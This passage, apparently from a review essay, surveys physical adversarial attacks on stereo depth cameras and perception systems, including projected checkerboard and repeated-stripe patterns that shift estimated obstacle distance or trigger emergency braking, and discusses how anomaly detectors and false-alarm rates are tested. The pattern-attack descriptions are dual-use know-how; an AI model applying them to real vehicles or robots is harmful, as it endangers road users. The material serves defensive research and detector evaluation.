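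In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) show that attackers can use simple repeating patterns to control fairly precisely the distance a stereo camera estimates. They trace the weakness to how these cameras sample pixels and to calibration. The attack needs no gradients or machine learning. They tested it on two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

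The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. In a test with a real vehicle at a controlled site, half a second of this attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used autonomous-driving framework. The evidence for higher speeds, up to 40 km/h, comes from a simulator.

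Bhupathiraju and colleagues report that state-of-the-art defences were ineffective, but they don't say in their summary of the results whether any of these was a novelty detector. An ordinary camera detector would probably struggle, because both images are genuine photographs of a striped surface and are consistent with each other. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, pointed out that fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error without an attacker. A detector may raise an alarm at every fence if its training data don't include such objects, but it may learn to accept the pattern if they do.

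The researchers' own defence targets the matching step, using similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths, presumably because a repeating pattern produces several good matches where a normal surface produces one. It doesn't depend on stripes being rare. Comparing the stereo depth with a LiDAR distance could also expose the error, if the system does this before the stereo depth has influenced the fused result.

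Half a second is five to ten frames at the usual 10 to 20 frames a second. A system that waits for three flagged frames in a row would still have time to react, but one that averages over ten seconds, as the tunnel robot does, would not.

### Attacks that survive outside the laboratory

Many digital attacks lose their effect when they are printed or the light changes. *DepthVanish* found that repeated textures can fool stereo depth estimation in digital tests but work poorly as physical patches. Adding regular gaps between the textures made the patches much more effective, and the new patches fooled an Intel RealSense camera in real conditions.

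*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) compares attacks that adjust individual pixels with attacks that search for an effective structure, such as repeated blocks. In tests that included a real vehicle, the pixel-level attacks had almost no effect under difficult conditions such as low light, while the structured patterns still worked. Repeated blocks create several identical regions, so stereo matching remains ambiguous even when the camera records colours badly.

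Given these results, a detector that catches faint pixel changes in the laboratory may be catching attacks that would have failed on the road anyway, and its detection rate on those changes doesn't show how well it would detect bold stripes. Testing on structured patterns would be more informative, ideally with harmless fences and road markings among the normal inputs.

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 attack studies published between 2019 and 2025 and found that most tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, while only some included physical tests. They acknowledged that cost, safety rules and access to equipment make road tests difficult, and recommended closed test tracks or setups that connect real hardware to a simulator. They also demonstrated their own combined infrared and LiDAR attack only in simulation.

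Of the 48 studies, 41 altered the sensor input and only six attacked the fusion stage. Sixteen proposed defences for multi-sensor systems, but Khan and colleagues say that these papers gave no empirical evidence that the recommended fusion could handle the attack they described. Showing that the combined sensors work at a tolerable false-alarm rate requires experiments beyond those that demonstrate the attack.

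### Industrial plants and routine service

Plants are easier to test than public roads because engineers can isolate them and run them for days. SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, is a well-known example. Its operators recorded seven days of normal operation and four days that included attacks. Because SWaT has real pumps, valves and tanks, an attack changes the physical process and the sensors record the consequences. The Londrina solar study used real power readings but added the attacks to the data afterwards, so it could not capture these effects.

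Some laboratory findings seem to hold on real machines. In the tunnel, the choice of features changed the alarm time by up to 47 seconds with the same kind of autoencoder, and it also had the largest effect on the results for street images. Pre-training helped with drone movements, as it often did with camera images, although the drone models also trained on attacks. Reconstruction error rose in real smoke even though the training data contained no smoke.

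Real trials also raise difficulties that rarely appear in a prepared data set. Scans can stop arriving, which leaves the detector with nothing to score. If nobody has recorded the machine's true position, engineers can't tell an early alarm from a false one. The machine also reacts to its own sensor errors. This helped the East Texas team, who used their drone's reaction as evidence, but it is harmful when a car brakes for a false obstacle.

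None of these trials took place in routine service, so they can't show how often a detector would interrupt a working fleet. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, engineers would need about 3,000 hours of normal operation without a false alarm, nearly 58 times the total flight time in *UAV-SEAD*.
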